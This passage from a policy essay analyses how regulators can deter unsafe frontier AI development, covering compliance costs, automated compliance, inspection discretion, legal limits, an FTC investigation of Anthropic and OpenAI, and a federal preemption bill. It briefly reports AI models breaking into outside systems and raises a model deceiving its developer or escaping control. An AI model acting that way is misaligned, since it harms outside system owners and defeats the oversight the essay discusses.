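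The better alternative, shown in the last row of the table, is to make both companies meet a standard. Safety then doubles, and both earn more than they did without a rule. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so unless the regulator requires it. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, and the harm falls on strangers, the model maker has little reason to invest, so a weak rule can't discourage it. Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties for breaking the rule. A small fine would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. If the specialist expected to lose only 0.01 by ignoring the 0.49 minimum, the model maker could cut its own contribution to 0.14, and the product would still end up at 0.49. If the model maker cut any further, the specialist would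 prefer to pay the fine.

The state laws on frontier AI avoid this problem because they apply to the model maker. A state that regulated only how hospitals or banks use AI could create it, particularly if it set the standard at or just below what careful companies already do.

### When AI does the paperwork

All these costs are for work done by people. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that AI systems will soon be able to do much of this work cheaply, which they call *automated compliance*. Their examples include running safety tests, looking for ways to make another model misbehave, watching for incidents, tracking changes in the law and filing reports. Some tasks will stay expensive. An AI agent can't guard a data center, some tests need human judgment, and automation can't shorten a six-month wait that a rule requires.

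Suppose an agency adds a procedure for developers it catches in a violation. The procedure costs $2 million, mostly in staff time, and AI cuts that cost by 90%. The table uses a $1 million fine, a 50% chance of being caught, and information worth $500,000 to the state.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the procedure | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Largest gain that the agency can deter | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
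| Value of the information | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Value of the information minus the cost | −$1.5 million | $300,000 |

A procedure that AI has made cheaper loses most of its deterrent effect, but the information it produces is now enough to justify requiring it. The agency could restore the old burden by ordering ten such procedures, but it would then have ten times as much to read. It would do better to rely on measures that AI can't make cheaper. In the running example, a four-week delay to the next release would still cost the developer about $40 million. The developer would also dislike having to show sensitive records to an inspector as much as before.

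Cheap paperwork would also weaken the regulatory tracks described earlier. In that example, a safer developer took a $2 million test to avoid $7 million of routine procedures. If automation cut the cost of those procedures by 90%, passing the test would save the developer only $700,000, and it would skip the test unless the test had also become much cheaper.

Automating a report may reduce its value, because people can discover problems while preparing it. Anthropic's staff found a break-in by one of the company's models while gathering material for METR. An AI system might miss some of what people would notice by chance, but it might also find problems they would miss, since it can read far more transcripts than any team. A more serious worry is that a developer might use a model to write the report on that same model's behavior. When the law requires a report on whether a model has deceived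 its developer, someone other than that model should check the answer.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislatures write "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a law against exporting models that would substantially help an amateur make a pathogen. It would take effect once a tool could identify such models with error rates of 1% or less, for no more than $10,000 per model. A small company could then afford to comply, and AI developers would have a reason to build the tool.

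The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the danger may appear before the tool is ready. That risk seems too great for a pathogen, and a state should be willing to make large developers pay for expensive human testing in the meantime. A trigger makes more sense for rules about lesser harms, or for extending an existing duty to smaller companies.

### What a wasteful procedure can still achieve

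Facebook's assessments look like a waste of money, but the order that required them mattered. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it (FTC, 2019). One of the three alleged violations was a failure to maintain a reasonable privacy program (FTC, *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*). Seven years earlier, the agency could not have fined the company at all for its original conduct. The order also required Facebook to keep for five years any documents that called its compliance into question, which gave investigators a right to evidence that the company might otherwise have thrown away.

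This is a good argument for clear duties and preserved records, but a weaker one for the assessments themselves, since those submitted to the FTC had identified no problems. California also could not repeat the result under SB 53, because the fine for breaking a duty remains capped at $1 million per violation.

A false report can also be useful because it can give an agency grounds for a penalty, as it did for federal officials when Cruise's required crash reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An agency can use a report this way only if it can compare the report with another source, such as the video of Cruise's crash.

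A modest burden may also deter violations that bring a modest gain. In the automation example, the fine alone would not keep a developer from skipping a minor test to gain $1.2 million, but adding the threat of a $2 million procedure would. Once AI has cut the procedure's cost to $200,000, the developer would skip the test.

### Four tests for a procedure

An agency can ask whether it would still want a procedure if it cost the developer nothing. For example, it would still want a log of what a company's agents did, but not a second copy of a form it already has. A procedure that fails this test is purely a burden, and the agency can defend it only as a penalty that adds enough to the maximum fine to deter. As automation makes paperwork less expensive to complete, paperwork that was useful only because of its expense will increasingly stop having any effect.

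Before the agency requires a report, it should know who will act on it. It can name the official who will read the report, set a date for a reply and decide which findings will lead to an inspection. If it can't spare anyone to read the report, it should usually drop the requirement or ask the developer to keep the records in case of an investigation. Collecting reports that nobody reads could do harm, because the public may assume that someone is checking them.

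A third test is whether the procedure varies with risk. Gray criticized Google for covering its search engine, video site and self-driving cars in one short assessment, which had to be so general that it contained little information about any of them. A small update to a chatbot shouldn't need the same review as an agent that can use the internet without supervision. The agency can ask for more tests and evidence where the danger is greater.

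Finally, the agency should decide when each procedure will end. Facebook's 2012 order was to last 20 years, and no one can predict that far ahead which AI safety tests will still make sense. If procedures expired after about three years, officials would have to justify keeping them, so useless ones would be less likely to accumulate.

But regulators shouldn't conclude that a report is useless just because it hasn't revealed a problem yet. Suppose five developers each file a summary every quarter, and after three years none of the 60 summaries has revealed a problem. The true share of summaries that would reveal one could still be as high as about one in 20. At that rate, if each summary costs $200,000, each useful one costs $4 million. That is far too much to pay to learn about a late document, but well worth paying to learn that a model has escaped its developer's control.

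## How much discretion a regulator should have

A state has to prove a violation in court to fine a developer $1 million. An agency that could order a review at any time and decide when it ended could cost the same developer $40 million by delaying one release for four weeks, without proving anything. That power could make up for a low cap on fines, but officials could also use it against a company that had annoyed the governor.

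A legislature can reduce this danger by fixing in advance how much scrutiny each type of event triggers, as in the action matrix for nuclear reactors. However, officials can then make less use of what they know about a particular company.

### What arbitrary scrutiny does to deterrence

A costly procedure deters violations only if breaking the rules makes a company more likely to face it. Let r be the chance that a developer that obeys the rules has to go through the procedure anyway, because officials made a mistake or dislike the company. The condition for deterrence becomes

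p × F + (p − r) × C ≥ g.

The table applies this to the running example, where the gain is $20 million, the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 50%.

| Chance that a compliant developer faces the procedure | Procedural cost needed to deter | Expected cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $39 million | $0 |
| 10% | $49 million | $4.9 million |
| 25% | $78 million | $19.5 million |
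| 50% | No cost is high enough | Not applicable |

In the last row, careful and careless developers are equally likely to face the procedure, so the procedure gives neither a reason to comply. If officials choose companies based on what their executives say in public, it will deter criticism of the government instead of unsafe releases.

Fixed triggers keep r low. They make the consequences of a violation predictable, and they protect the agency's staff. If a politician calls an inspector to demand harsher or gentler treatment of a company, the inspector can point to the published table.

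Developers can game a rule that triggers a review if they know about it. If the third late report in a year leads to a review, a developer can safely file two reports late. No list of triggers will cover failures that nobody has thought of yet, which is a serious weakness for a technology that changes this fast. Inspectors who follow fixed rules can also end up in places where there is little to find.

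### An experiment with inspections by rule

The economists who tested auditors in Gujarat also ran an experiment on the state's own inspectors. The pollution regulator was supposed to inspect each plant a minimum number of times, but it often fell short. In the experiment, it raised inspections to that minimum at a random set of plants and inspected the rest as usual. Inspectors therefore did not choose which plants got the extra visits.

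Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra visits roughly doubled the inspection rate but increased the plants' compliance only slightly. According to a working-paper version, inspectors cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others. But the inspectors were no more likely to catch extreme polluters, the plants on which the regulator usually imposed serious costs.

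The experiment both added inspections and took away the inspectors' choice of where to make them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues used records of about 10,000 interactions between the regulator and plants to model how the regulator chooses plants to inspect and how plants respond. They estimated that half of all plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random.

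A legislature that noticed the agency was missing the minimum might have ordered it to comply, and the extra spending would have achieved very little. But the threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and the study measured pollution, not fairness, so it can't show whether a regulator with the same freedom would use it to harass a company or spare a friend.

The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about plants' pollution. That is encouraging, because an AI agency will also start with poor information. But the agency will have far fewer firms to choose among. With five developers, the useful choice is which model, test or set of logs to examine, and inspectors can make it without deciding which company to burden.

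This suggests that rules should set how much scrutiny a developer gets, and inspectors should choose what to examine. If a skipped test triggered a 40-hour review, as in the earlier example, inspectors could spend those hours wherever they expected to find problems. If they needed more time, a senior official would have to approve it and give reasons in writing.

The agency should also pick some of its checks at random, to catch problems inspectors don't suspect and to test their hunches. Suppose it can make 100 checks, and a check chosen by inspectors brings three times the benefit of a random one. Making 20 of them random would lower the total benefit by about 13%, or less if inspectors gave up their least promising ideas first. A new agency might reasonably start with more random checks and cut back as it learns where the problems are.

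### Legal limits in the United States and Europe

An American agency has only the powers that a legislature has given it. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a law the FTC had used for decades to recover money for consumers only let it seek court orders to stop misconduct. In 2024, federal courts also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A state office that receives incident reports therefore can't start ordering 200-hour reviews, even if they would be a good deterrent, unless the legislature authorizes them.

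An agency must use its power reasonably. Federal courts can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", so in practice an agency has to consider the evidence, explain its decision and justify any difference in how it treats similar companies. State courts apply comparable tests to state agencies.

These protections are weakest at the start of an investigation. In 1950 the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information merely because it suspects a violation, or because it wants to be sure there isn't one, as long as the demand is within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant. In 1980 the Court held that the expense of defending against an FTC complaint didn't justify letting an oil company challenge the complaint before the case was over. So a judge who would overturn an unreasonable order might not stop an investigation that costs the company just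 as much.

Under the First Amendment, states can generally require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but courts are much more suspicious of laws that make companies state opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A frontier developer could argue that a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. A requirement to report confidentially what happened and when would be easier to defend.

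The First Amendment also restricts threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, of pressing insurers to drop it for supporting gun rights. Vullo had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that the department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional, because officials may not use their power over one company to punish someone else's speech. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had been unclear at the time.

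DIGIT, New York's AI office, is in the same department. It could lawfully ease its scrutiny of a developer that finished its safety tests. But it couldn't lawfully punish a developer because officials disliked its political views, or offer to overlook a cloud company's late reports if the company cut off that developer.

In Europe, the main limit on a regulator's discretion is proportionality. A measure has to be suited to its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. The AI Act requires the Commission to take proportionality into account when it sets fines. Under this principle, a regulator would find it very hard to defend an investigation that did nothing but burden a developer. For example, a long questionnaire isn't necessary if a short one would produce the same information.

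### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, after models from several of them broke into outside systems. On October 14 it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

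The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but, as in the Facebook case, it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation (as of 2025) if the company has broken an earlier order or certain rules. The investigation could therefore cost either company far more than any immediate penalty. If answering the demands took $10 million of lawyers' and engineers' time, the company would spend ten times California's maximum fine, even if it had done nothing wrong.

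Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe such risks to investors. It said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's views on AI safety. Companies have a legal incentive to list every plausible risk in these filings, so the warning isn't a forecast.

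There is a good case that the FTC is simply finding facts. The break-ins happened, and some became known only later. To decide whether a company misled customers about safety, the agency has to compare the company's marketing with its internal records, and the subpoenas cover both. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC has used the same authority against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

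A suspicious reader might think the investigation itself is meant to punish Anthropic. President Trump attacked the company's chief executive in a social media post in September, and the company is in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted that Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force. The demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic published its plans for the share sale, when bad news could do the most damage.

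The evidence doesn't fully support Curi's claim that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning. OpenAI got a document demand of the same length, and an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, although the agency hasn't named them. Better evidence will come from whether rivals with similar incidents face similar demands, and whether the FTC narrows its questions as it gets answers.

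If a company can show that an investigation is retaliation for its speech, a court may stop it. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, for this reason, and the agency appealed. But retaliation is hard to prove when there is also a real incident to investigate. If the FTC had announced in advance that any break-in by a company's agents would lead to a standard document demand, Anthropic would have less reason to suspect a political motive, and the agency could more easily deny one.

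### Federal bills that would displace state duties

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026, combines discretion with fixed limits. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

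The secretary would still decide when a risk is imminent, which no one could settle in advance with a table of triggers. But a secretary who wanted to punish a company would have to give a written reason and defend it within weeks. The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million.

For ordinary duties such as audits and incident reports, the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the developer in the running example were in violation for the two weeks it gained, the maximum fine would be $14 million. With a 50% chance of being caught, the deterrence gap would still be $13 million, compared with $19.5 million under California's law.

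In return, the July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties.

The bill has not become law, and its terms are changing. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On November 19, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November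 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.

The administration also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, through a December 2025 executive order, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of them. The advocacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Pressure can also work without legal authority. A Utah bill with duties similar to California's failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

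Industry groups want one national standard, and duplicate state reports do waste scarce staff time. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

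Even an unsuccessful attempt to override state laws can weaken a regulator's leverage now, because a developer will care less about future scrutiny if it thinks the law may soon disappear. In the model of two inspection groups, if the law has a chance h of disappearing before the next period, the discount factor falls from β to β(1 − h). The table uses the inspection rates from the earlier worked example, with β = 0.9 and costs given as multiples of the maximum fine.

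| Chance each period that the state law disappears | Highest cost at which a targeted firm complies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.65 |

Leverage adds to the expected fine of 0.5, but a 20% chance removes more than half of that addition. The developer also has reason to delay its answers to state officials and to lobby for a federal law that would end their inquiries.

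The calculation assumes that nothing replaces the state law. If a federal agency took over each developer's record and continued any closer scrutiny already under way, a developer would gain little by waiting. Trahan's new outline would help by letting stronger state laws survive, but it could lead to disputes over which laws are stronger. For example, a state law might have lower fines than the federal one but stricter audits, making it unclear which was more protective overall. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the state laws that survive and letting states finish investigations they have already begun.
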